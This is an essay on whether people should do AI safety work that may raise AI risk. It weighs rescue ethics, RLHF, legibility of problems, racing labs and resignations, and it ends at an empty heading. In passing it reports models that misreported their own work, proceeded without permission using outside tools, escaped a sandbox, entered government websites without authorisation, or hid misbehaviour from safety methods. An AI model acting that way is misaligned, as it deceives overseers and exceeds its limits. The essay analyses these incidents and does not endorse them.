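# Helping to reduce AI risk when the help may increase it

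## The duty to help when helping may do harm

AI safety work aims to lower the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. It includes technical research, such as training models to do what their makers intend, as well as testing models for dangerous abilities, pressing governments for regulation and funding any of this work. But it can also raise the risk. A method that makes a model more obedient may also make it a better product, and the income from that product helps pay for the next, more powerful model. Anyone who does, funds or judges this work therefore needs to know what a person morally ought to do when they want to help but cannot be sure they will.

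People in the field share this doubt. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that work on this scale probably has only slightly better than even odds of doing good, and that he must live with the possibility that his overall effect will be negative. He also called AI safety a great cause to work in.

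The question is urgent in late 2026 because people who want to reduce AI risk are acting in opposite ways. Some stay at the leading AI companies to make the models safer, while others resign. In October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave. AI systems are also becoming more capable so quickly that there may be little time to notice and correct a mistaken attempt to help.

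### Beneficence and the duty of rescue

Philosophers use the term beneficence for acting to benefit others and for the moral reasons or duties to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* places beneficent acts on a continuum from weak obligations, such as helping a stranger with a heavy door, through strict ones, such as aiding an injured person in the next seat after a car crash, to heroism that nobody can demand. Acts that go beyond obligation are supererogatory, meaning good to do but not wrong to leave undone. Philosophers disagree about where obligation ends. Bernard Gert thought there was no general obligation to help, because outside special roles such as a doctor's, morality forbids causing harm but only encourages preventing it. Most moral philosophers accept both a duty to help and a duty not to harm, and treat them as separate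 duties.

The duty of rescue is one of the stricter duties to help. It requires us to help someone in grave danger when we can do so with only a modest sacrifice. *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972), an essay about refugees starving in East Bengal, gives the standard illustration. Someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. He ought to wade in, because muddying his clothes matters very little beside the child's death. Singer's general principle is that if we can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it, whether the victim is ten yards or ten thousand miles away and however many other people could help instead.

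In 1998 T. M. Scanlon argued for a similar duty from contractualism, his theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. Under his Rescue Principle, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, it is wrong not to prevent something very bad from happening to someone when we could do so with a slight or even moderate sacrifice. His reasoning is that a person left to drown has a much stronger objection to a rule that lets us walk on than we have to a rule that makes us stop.

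Most of the debate since then has been about how much we must sacrifice. Singer thought we should give until giving more would cause us as much suffering as it relieves. Scanlon required only a moderate sacrifice, and Elizabeth Ashford replied that his reasoning implies a large one, such as giving up most of our income. The debate assumes that the sacrifice will rescue someone.

### The assumption that the attempt helps

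Singer's and Scanlon's principles both apply if we can prevent the bad thing, and the man at the pond knows that he can. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* points out that the story also tacitly assumes that there are no other children around who might jump in because they expect a rescue too, and that the child goes home to her parents and a happy life. Such certainty is normal in moral philosophy, which often uses artificial examples of this kind, as the encyclopedia's entry on contractualism observes.

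Singer did take some account of harm. He explained that his phrase about comparable importance includes "without causing anything else comparably bad to happen". This means a rescuer has no duty to act if he knows that the rescue will do as much damage as it prevents, but it does not settle what he should do if he only thinks that it might. In a later postscript Singer added that we have no obligation to give aid unless it is likely to be effective, which accounts for the chance that aid will fail but not the chance that it will make things worse.

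The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on beneficence reports a more careful formula with the same gap, under which a person has an obligation to help when someone else risks a serious loss, help is necessary to prevent it and likely to succeed, and helping brings the helper no significant risk or burden that would outweigh the benefit. The formula includes risks to the helper but not to bystanders whom the rescue might injure.

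Singer came closest to the problem when he answered people who said that famine relief backfires because feeding refugees merely postpones starvation until their children's generation. He thought there was very good evidence for this worry about population, but he denied that it excused anyone from the duty to help. If relief only postpones famine, he argued, we should put our effort into population control. That is a good answer when a better means is available and its effects are clear, but it helps less when every available measure might also backfire, as may be true of AI safety.

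Singer also put the burden of proof on those who hold back. Some people said that private giving lets governments escape their responsibilities, and he replied that anyone who refuses to give for that reason must show that refusing will do some good. That rule is reasonable when the benefit is plain and the harm is speculative. Singer thought the facts about famine were beyond dispute, but he conceded that some public questions need expert assessment before anyone takes sides. AI risk is surely one of those questions, and the benefit of helping with it is about as speculative as the harm.

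Wenar (2003), in *What we owe to distant others*, argued that the facts were not so clear even for aid. He wrote that nearly all moral theorists since Singer had assumed that a small sacrifice by the rich brings a great benefit to the poor, and that the research on aid did not support their confidence. Relief agencies may have to give food to a local army to reach the hungry, and free food and medical care may encourage the fighters to carry on. Without concluding that aid fails, Wenar argued that a donor often cannot tell whether the situation is like pulling a child from a shallow pond or like pushing through a crowd at the edge of a dock to reach a child who has fallen in, where the push may knock someone else into the water.

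In *Being Good in a World of Need* (2019), Larry Temkin described another harm, which can occur without corruption or war. Aid groups pay better than poor governments, so they draw doctors, engineers and teachers out of public service, and that loss is easy to overlook. He also presented the economist Angus Deaton's view that aid reduces governments' need to answer to their citizens and may do more harm than good overall. *Aid Scepticism and Effective Altruism* (2019), a reply to Temkin, argues that his critique offers little empirical justification for his conclusions. Both sides can draw on more than fifty years of aid, including figures on poverty and infant mortality, though researchers still disagree about how to read that record. AI safety has no comparable record, because nobody can count the catastrophes that did not happen.

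### Sign, backfire, expected value and counterfactual effect

The sign of an action is whether its overall effect is good (positive) or bad (negative). A levee that keeps one village dry and floods two others downstream has a negative sign. An attempt to reduce a risk backfires when it increases that risk, as when a controlled burn meant to prevent a wildfire starts one.

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A treatment with a 90% chance of saving ten patients and a 10% chance of killing ten has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10, or eight lives saved. The treatment will either save ten patients or kill ten, so eight is an average rather than a possible result.

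The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between what happens if one takes it and what would have happened otherwise. If an aid group hires a doctor who treats 1,000 patients a year, but she would have treated 900 in a public hospital, hiring her adds 100 patients a year, not 1,000. Estimating a safety researcher's contribution requires the same subtraction.

### The publication case

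A researcher must decide whether to publish a training method that makes AI models follow instructions more reliably and also makes them more useful and cheaper to deploy. If she does not publish it, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If she does, there is a 60% chance that the risk falls to 9% and a 40% chance that it rises to 11%. These figures are invented, and nobody has real ones this precise.

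Whether the method lowers or raises the risk depends on how other people respond to it. If companies apply it to models they would have released anyway, those models are less likely to act against human instructions, and the risk falls. But the risk may rise if the method leads companies to release models they would otherwise have held back, or brings in money that speeds up development of the next generation.

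The expected change in risk is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (+1) = −0.2 percentage points, which lowers the risk from 10% to 9.8%. If the catastrophe were human extinction, with about eight billion people alive, that would mean 16 million fewer expected deaths. If the method turned out to raise the risk, the one-point rise would mean 80 million more expected deaths.

Publishing takes the researcher perhaps a few days' work, so the sacrifice asked of her is similar to that asked of the man at the pond. But even if the method helps, a 9% chance of catastrophe remains, so she can't prevent it the way he can prevent a drowning. Publishing has roughly a 0.6% chance of averting a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened and a 0.4% chance of causing one that would not. It therefore falls far short of the condition, read literally, that help must be likely to prevent the loss. The formula does allow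 help to work "collaboratively", and one could count her paper as part of a larger effort that is likely to succeed. But then she has to know whether the paper advances the effort or sets it back, which is the question of sign again.

### Good in expectation, permitted, required

Three questions about the researcher are easy to confuse: whether publishing is good in expectation, whether it is morally permitted, and whether it is morally required. With the figures given, publishing is good in expectation. For a utilitarian who goes by expected consequences, that answers all three questions, because the right action is whichever available one has the best expected balance of good over bad. On most other moral views, publishing could be good in expectation without being required, or even permitted.

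The encyclopedia's entry on contractualism recounts two cases from the philosopher Frances Kamm. In both, a city adopts a policy knowing that it will save five patients for every pedestrian it kills. The first policy lets ambulances speed to hospital. The second forbids their drivers to brake for a pedestrian in the road whenever the delay would kill the five patients inside. Many people think the first policy is permissible and the second is not, so they don't think a policy is permissible just because it saves more lives than it takes.

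An act can be permissible without being required. A doctor who treats patients in an epidemic without protective equipment may do a great deal of good in expectation, and she is free to do so, but ordinary morality does not require it.

A person may even be required to do what is worse in expectation. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* describes a man hurrying to catch the weekly plane to Africa, where a famine relief operation will stall without him. He passes a drowning child. If he saves her, he will miss the plane and more lives will be lost. The article argues that he must still save her, because the direct encounter gives her a right to his help. A consequentialist can answer that he should catch the plane, and that our contrary feeling is a psychological effect of having the child in front of us. The dispute matters for AI safety work because nobody directly encounters the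 future victims of a catastrophe. Singer gives physical closeness no weight, but on the article's view the duty of rescue normally requires closeness, so any duty to prevent an AI catastrophe would need another basis, such as general beneficence.

### The order of the decision

Someone in the researcher's position can make the decision in eight steps. It makes sense to look for ways the work could backfire before estimating anything, because an estimate will leave out whatever nobody has looked for.

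1. Check whether the work would speed up dangerous AI.
2. Check whether it would make a race between developers look acceptable, draw effort away from better measures or equip people who intend harm.
3. Estimate whether it lowers the risk on balance.
4. If the evidence supports no single estimate, find a defensible way to decide without one.
5. Ask whether a rescue attempt that may do harm is required, permitted or wrong.
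6. Decide how much more a harm one causes should count than an equal benefit one provides.
7. Test the appeal to caution, which people can make for acting as well as for holding back.
8. Take account of others who face the same choice, and arrange the work so that a mistake does limited damage.

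## Checking whether safety work speeds up dangerous AI

Safety work can bring dangerous AI closer in four main ways. A safety method may make AI more profitable, which speeds up its development. Warnings about AI may draw people and money into building it. Solving one safety problem may remove a company's reason for holding a model back while other problems remain. A safeguard may prevent small failures but stop working once AI is powerful enough for a failure to be disastrous.

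### Methods that also add capability

People in the field have argued most about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers the raters prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Paul Christiano began working on RLHF at OpenAI in 2017 as alignment research, which is about getting AI to do what people intend. He expected simple versions to have problems with very powerful systems, whose actions are hard for people to judge, but thought better methods would have to build on RLHF.

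*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used human feedback to train its language model GPT-3. Forty contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own. Raters preferred answers from a version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They preferred a 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Safety also improved. On tasks where the answer should come only from a text the user supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3.

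Human feedback had made the small model's abilities easier to use, which customers pay for, but the model almost certainly contained no more knowledge than the large one. OpenAI released ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF, in November 2022, and by January ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended RLHF research. He argued that researchers learn little about harder alignment problems until they have put the basic solutions into practice. He also argued that RLHF had little effect on companies' income at the time and that others would have developed it anyway. He thought it would be unwise to keep models unhelpful on purpose, because people would underestimate what AI could do and then abruptly speed up development when they found out. His wild guess was that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward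 by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano thought this far too high until Habryka explained that he was counting all AI investment in 2023, perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano then accepted that ChatGPT might have increased investment by 2–5%, and guessed that this would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka thought the extra investment was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general-purpose AI. Multiplying the two guesses gives three to ten weeks. This estimate leaves out the small chance, in Habryka's view, that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

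Losing even a few weeks could matter. Christiano thought that losing a week in 2018 did little harm, since few people were then working to reduce the risk. By the same reasoning, losing a week does more harm today, when more people are.

If others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's team did little harm and little good. When a commenter pressed this point, Christiano replied that most science only makes things happen sooner, and that this can matter a lot. The same applies to the researcher in the publication case, whose method, like RLHF, is both safer and more useful. If a company would discover her method within three months anyway, publishing brings both the benefit and the danger forward by at most three months, so her two possible results, a 9% risk and an 11% risk, should both move closer to 10%.

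By 2025 people were raising the same worry about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and about evaluations, which test what a model can do. Finding out why a model makes mistakes helps researchers build one that makes fewer, and companies want reliable products. A test of whether a model can carry out a long hacking operation also gives the model's developers a score to improve.

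One reply compares how many people work on safety and on capabilities. Suppose ten times as many work on capabilities, with about equal skill. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, progress there would speed up by less than 10%, and the accidental help from safety research must be much smaller than that. But if safety researchers stopped publishing to avoid giving any help, their own field might slow down by half. This argument is strong for the average project but weaker for one like RLHF, where a small team removed an obstacle that larger teams had neglected.

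The argument also assumes that the two fields will keep advancing at about their present relative speeds. This could change as AI takes over more of the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety may then be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure. For example, a model that hides its misbehaviour can make a safety method appear to work.

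There is also evidence that evaluations can slow the development of dangerous AI. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI ran internal tests on an upcoming model, Astra, and concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. Because of this result, OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

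### Attention, talent and money

Concern about safety may have affected the pace of AI most by helping to create the leading companies. Shane Legg had written about the dangers of superintelligent machines before he, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis and Legg met an important early investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI safety institute helped organise. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested after Yudkowsky's writing had persuaded him to worry about AI.

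In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Elon Musk by email that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and others announced OpenAI in December. Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's grant-maker, gave it $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined the board, hoping to influence its approach to safety. Dario Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million.

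Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence, because he helped DeepMind get funding and was crucial to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was provoking a critic, so the ranking deserves little weight, but the two specific claims fit the history.

The best reply is that powerful AI would have come anyway. Google set up a deep learning team in 2011, and Google's language researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, without alignment in mind. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that the next step, training a transformer on large amounts of text before giving it a particular task, also had nothing to do with alignment. But Alec Radford took that step at OpenAI, which might not have existed if its founders had been less worried about AI risk.

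Christiano warned that people who credit each such event with an enormous effect end up explaining the growth of AI investment many times over. Another commenter replied that the variances of independent effects add, so a hundred events that each move investment up or down by $10 billion will together typically move it by about $100 billion, not $1 trillion. Many decisions can therefore have large effects without double counting, and founding a lab is surely one of the larger ones.

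The founders argue in their defence that a company that cares about safety will handle powerful AI better than the one that would otherwise have led. That may be true, but people could use the same argument to excuse almost any race, so the next check covers it. Smaller projects can carry a similar risk, because researchers change employers. Two of the people who worked on InstructGPT had left OpenAI by the time the paper appeared, one for Anthropic and the other for a non-profit research centre. Someone who funds a training programme for safety researchers is also paying to train people whom any AI company can hire.

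### Earlier deployment

Wei Dai, a computer engineer long involved in AI safety, argues in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that even fully solving a safety problem can do harm. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, and illegible if they can't. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while a legible problem remains open, but they may well deploy it while an illegible one does, because they don't know there is a reason to wait. Solving legible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

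Suppose, for example, that companies will solve the visible problems in five years and deploy then, while the hidden problems will take seven. A dangerous system would be in use for two years. Solving the visible problems a year sooner would extend that period to three years, and solving the hidden problems a year sooner would cut it to one. Making the hidden problems visible, without solving any of them, would remove the dangerous period, because companies would wait the full seven years to deploy. This is why Dai thinks making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

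*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* gives examples of hidden problems, including the concentration of power after general AI arrives, the need for AI to be competent at philosophy, and the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good. A company seems unlikely to delay a product over any of these.

The argument holds even if nobody is falsely reassured about the problems that researchers have solved. It also implies that a project can go from helpful to harmful while it is under way. Someone may start on an obscure problem, where the work can only help, and then persuade the whole industry that the problem matters. After that, solving it removes a reason to wait, and the work may begin to do harm if other problems are still hidden.

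Dai discusses a reply, which he draws from Christiano's defence of RLHF, that researchers may have to solve visible problems before they can solve hidden ones. For example, they may have to align present models before they can align much stronger ones. Dai accepts that this can happen, but he asks whether some less visible problems would still be safer to work on.

A more damaging objection is that leaders may not wait even for problems they can see. If they knew that an AI had a 20% chance of a catastrophic fault, they might deploy it anyway for fear of their competitors. In that case, solving visible problems would not speed up deployment, and it would be more valuable because companies would otherwise deploy with those problems unsolved. Making hidden problems visible would achieve much less than Dai hopes. So a person's view of his advice should depend largely on how they expect leaders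 to respond when shown a serious problem.

In September 2026 OpenAI was about to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it had done worse than its predecessor in two areas of the company's alignment tests. It sometimes gave users false accounts of what it had or had not done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI dropped the release. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

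Safety work delayed this release. The case also supports Dai's premise, since leaders waited after tests showed them a problem. Testing delays a release when it finds a problem, but a training method that fixes the problem lets the release go ahead. The method in the publication case is a fix of this kind, so a company in OpenAI's position would want it.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold back an agent that misreports its own work, so its decision is weak evidence of how it would treat a problem that customers would never notice. The delay was also short. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*), and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

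### Failure at greater power

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, make the more radical argument that safety measures do harm even if they add no capability and mislead nobody. They start with a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because the chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, and she would die instead of breaking a few bones.

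The version about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen at some point. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. If we expect things to go worse if we do something than if we don't, we shouldn't do it.

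It follows that we should not provide safety measures. The second and third premises are about expected outcomes, so the argument can hold under some uncertainty. A fall from higher up a cliff is worse on average, even though there may be pillows as well as spikes at the bottom. The argument does not rule out all safety measures. For example, sterilising a scalpel does not lead to more dangerous scalpels.

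Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. An optimist denies the first premise and hopes that safety will improve quickly enough to prevent failure altogether. Making failures rarer isn't enough, because it postpones the next one until AI is more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so quickly. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect safety is also much harder to achieve than damage, because it requires precise control, while almost any careless use of great power is harmful. And if AI helps with safety, the balance between its power to protect and its power to harm will fluctuate, so one bad moment may be enough for safety to fail.

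A second reply is to soften the fall, as a safety net would. The paper argues that limiting the damage of a powerful system meets the same obstacles. It concedes, though, that handles fixed to the cliff might be a good idea, since they make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down.

The third reply is that failures after the first also matter. If a terrorist is going to blow up a village, a town and a city, and we can save only the village, we should save it, even though the first explosion will then be bigger. The authors accept this when the later disasters are certain to happen regardless. They doubt that this is true of AI, because an early failure might make a later one less likely. People might also learn from a failure, but the authors answer that if their reasoning is right about one climb, it applies to every climb.

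The analogy fails on this last answer. A climber who falls has to start again from the ground, but an AI company that has an accident keeps its computers, its models and everything its staff have learned, so it resumes from about the height it fell from. Withholding a safeguard therefore keeps AI at a low height only if an early failure makes people stop.

Suppose that without a certain safeguard, an early AI failure kills 10,000 people and has a 10% chance of leading the world to stop developing AI. Otherwise, AI causes human extinction. With the safeguard, the early failure doesn't happen, and safety work has a 20% chance of preventing extinction. The risk of extinction is then 90% without the safeguard and 80% with it, so we should provide it. If the 10% and the 20% were swapped, we should withhold it, unless we think it wrong to let 10,000 people die for the sake of a warning. The first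 premise amounts to assuming that the safeguard has no chance of success, and the argument is much weaker once that chance is comparable to the chance that an early failure would stop development.

Small failures do have some effect. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Beaumont reported that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in September, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. These failures killed nobody, and they led to temporary pauses at one company, not a permanent stop. But they suggest that safety work which reveals small failures is less open to the climber argument than work which only prevents them,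 because people can react to the warning while AI is still fairly weak.

### Careful labs and reckless labs

The effect of a safeguard also depends on who adopts it. Suppose a careful lab and a reckless lab are racing to build the first AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and whichever finishes first determines the outcome. The careful lab has a 70% chance of finishing first, and its AI would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe, compared with 20% for the reckless lab's. The overall risk is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20%, or 9.5%.

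Now someone invents a safety method that cuts the careful lab's risk to 3% but takes time to apply. The reckless lab ignores it. If the careful lab's chance of finishing first falls to 55%, the overall risk is 0.55 × 3% + 0.45 × 20%, or 10.65%, so the method has increased the risk. The method would have lowered the risk if the careful lab had kept at least a 62% chance of finishing first.

Companies slow down at different times. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its work that August, only days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. A pause by one company gives the other time to move ahead, though this doesn't show that either was reckless. OpenAI has since proposed that all developers be required to meet the same safety conditions before they build more capable systems,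 arguing that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. This is the best answer to the problem of uneven adoption, provided that the rules also bind the reckless labs.

Without such rules, reckless labs won't use an alignment method that greatly reduces a model's performance, so the method slows only careful labs. Ouyang and colleagues call the performance lost through alignment the "alignment tax". If the tax is zero or negative, every lab adopts the method, but then it probably also improves the product and speeds up development. In the publication case, the researcher's method is useful and has a low tax, so she should worry less about reckless labs ignoring it than about how much it will speed up all the labs.

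### Questions to put to a project

1. Would a company with no interest in safety pay for this result? If so, someone will probably produce it anyway, and the project's main effect on speed is to make it arrive earlier.
2. How much earlier, in weeks or months? What safety work would people have done in that time?
3. Does the project find problems or cure them? Finding a problem tends to delay a release, and curing it tends to allow one.
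4. If the project succeeds, who will decide something differently, and which serious problems will that person still not see?
5. Who will adopt the result, and what will it cost them in time or performance?
6. If the project prevents a small failure, would that failure have made anyone stop? Could the project reveal such failures instead of only preventing them?
7. Where will the people and the money go afterwards? A training programme can count how many of its graduates now work on making models more capable.
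8. What measurements would show that safety is keeping up? Chan and colleagues suggest that companies test how well AI performs safety research and capabilities research, and survey staff on how much it speeds up each.

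## Checking whether safety work excuses racing, diverts resources or aids misuse

Safety work can raise the risk of catastrophe even if it doesn't make AI more capable. A company's safety research can make a dangerous race look responsible, so that fewer people try to stop it. A weak project can take money, staff and lawmakers' time from a better one. A method that makes AI follow instructions also makes it follow the instructions of people who plan to do great harm.

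### How safety staff can make a race look responsible

AI companies race when each hurries to build powerful AI before its rivals and takes less care as a result. To race, a company needs investors, skilled staff and governments that leave it alone, and a reputation for safety helps it get them. An engineer who would refuse to work for a reckless company may join a careful one. A legislator who learns that a company employs many safety researchers may decide that a new law can wait. Both may be right that the company is better than its rivals, but their choices still help it build powerful AI faster.

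In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his judgement that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff understood the risks, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would act as responsibly. According to Fortune (2026), he also thought both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. On this account, Anthropic's concern about AI gave it a reason to join the race.

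Two Anthropic employees who stayed agreed with parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

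Any company can defend itself in this way. Bengio (2026) writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that each American company claims to be the only one that will deploy powerful AI morally. At most one can be right, and employees are badly placed to judge which, because they know their colleagues' good intentions much better than those of people at a rival.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. Benton (2026), *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes safety researchers who feel trapped. If they stop, "other, less conscientious people take their place", and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. He thinks competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He was about to join METR, an independent organisation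 that assesses risks from AI systems.

Bengio made his appeal on 8 October, in an open letter on the news site Transformer. He accepted that there are real reasons to stay, but argued that safety efforts inside the companies do not slow the race enough and sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. That warning deserves to be taken seriously, but Bengio was also recruiting. He runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safe AI, and he wrote that it and similar groups lack "people like you".

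On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build AI that improves itself, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The non-profit Center for AI Safety, which led the effort, called the signatories a rare coalition in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who belongs to a movement that wants AI development to go faster (Constantin, *'Not a safe AI company'*, 2026). Someone with that view can agree that the branding misleads people without thinking that Anthropic is moving too fast, so the range of signatories is better evidence about the branding than about the danger of Anthropic's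 work.

The organisers complained that in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, has accused the company of dropping the "veneer of safety" it used to market itself. People may have joined the company or invested in it because of the commitments. A defender could reply that a company that pauses alone only hands the lead to someone worse, but if so, that was just as true when Anthropic made the commitments.

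*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week. It did not prevent Anthropic from raising over $81 billion, but one day was very little time to change investors' minds, so this is almost no evidence about whether such criticism can work.

*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (Soares, 2026) offers a useful way to judge a company that says it races only because it can't stop the race. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a signatory of the statement, is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology more safely than others would. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. The companies' record on this is mixed. Bengio reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told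 the UN Security Council, as he did, that AI development needs to slow down. But Nolan reports that OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model in late August. Benton adds that companies could face antitrust lawsuits if they agreed to restrain themselves together, so some obstacles are outside their control.

### The case for staying

People who stay at AI companies can study models that outsiders cannot. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, which did badly in its alignment tests, so outside researchers could not study it themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing in *Against racing to AGI*, but they give two reasons why such access matters. Results from weaker systems may not hold for stronger ones. Highly capable AI may also be able to do alignment research, so researchers with the best models could make faster progress.

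Working inside a company does not guarantee access to its resources, however. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI broke the promise, and the company disbanded the team in 2024.

Staff can also influence what a company releases. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because its staff had designed and run tests and reported bad results to leaders who were willing to listen. An outside critic could have complained about the model only after its release. Nolan also reports that, partly in response to a July letter from more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. The letter called for tools to slow the automated development of AI,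 and it carried weight mostly because the people who signed it still worked at those companies.

The companies justify building frontier models, the most advanced at any time, by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway and careful developers should lead. The two invented labs from the previous check show how strong this argument can be. With both in the race, the overall risk of catastrophe was 9.5%. If the careful lab closed, the reckless lab would be sure to win and the risk would rise to 20%. Closing would reduce the overall risk only if it also cut the reckless lab's own risk from 20% to below 9.5%.

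The reckless lab might take more time over safety once its main rival had gone. Governments might also act if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars shut down and announced that its product could kill everyone. But halving a rival's risk is a lot to expect from one announcement, and the closed company could no longer test frontier models of its own. Instead of closing, it might do better to stop training more powerful models and spend its remaining money on safety research.

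Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic also claim that safety and capability go together, because more powerful models follow users' intentions better most of the time. Nolan notes that when those models go wrong, the consequences can be more severe.

The risk of a less careful replacement is a weaker reason to stay than it first appears. If a safety researcher does 10 units of good a year at a company and her replacement would do 7, staying adds only 3. She should leave if she could add 5 at an independent testing organisation. She has a strong reason to stay only if her replacement would be much worse or the company would not replace her.

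But the case against staying is also weaker if the company can easily replace her. It will then keep its reputation for safety whether or not she leaves, so her presence does little to excuse the race. One person's resignation changes much only if the company can't replace them or the public notices. If hundreds of people left together, as Bengio hopes, the company could lose both its reputation and its ability to make its models safer. Whether that did good or harm would depend on whether the company then slowed down.

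*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk after Coxon's post, to which calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies also contributed. Nolan points out that such resignations are not uncommon, and that this one differed because people still at the company backed it. Leaving was therefore only part of what made the warning effective. Coxon suggested that researchers might take "this moment to call for different conditions" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), which they can do without resigning.

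The critics' argument applies most to people who stay and keep quiet. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who accept that the race is happening and just try to make their own work as safe as possible. Someone in that position lends the company credibility and gets little influence in return. Anyone who stays should be able to name a decision that went differently because they were there, and be willing to say publicly how large they think the risk is. If they can do neither after a year or so, the case for leaving is much stronger.

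### How racing uses up the time that safety research needs

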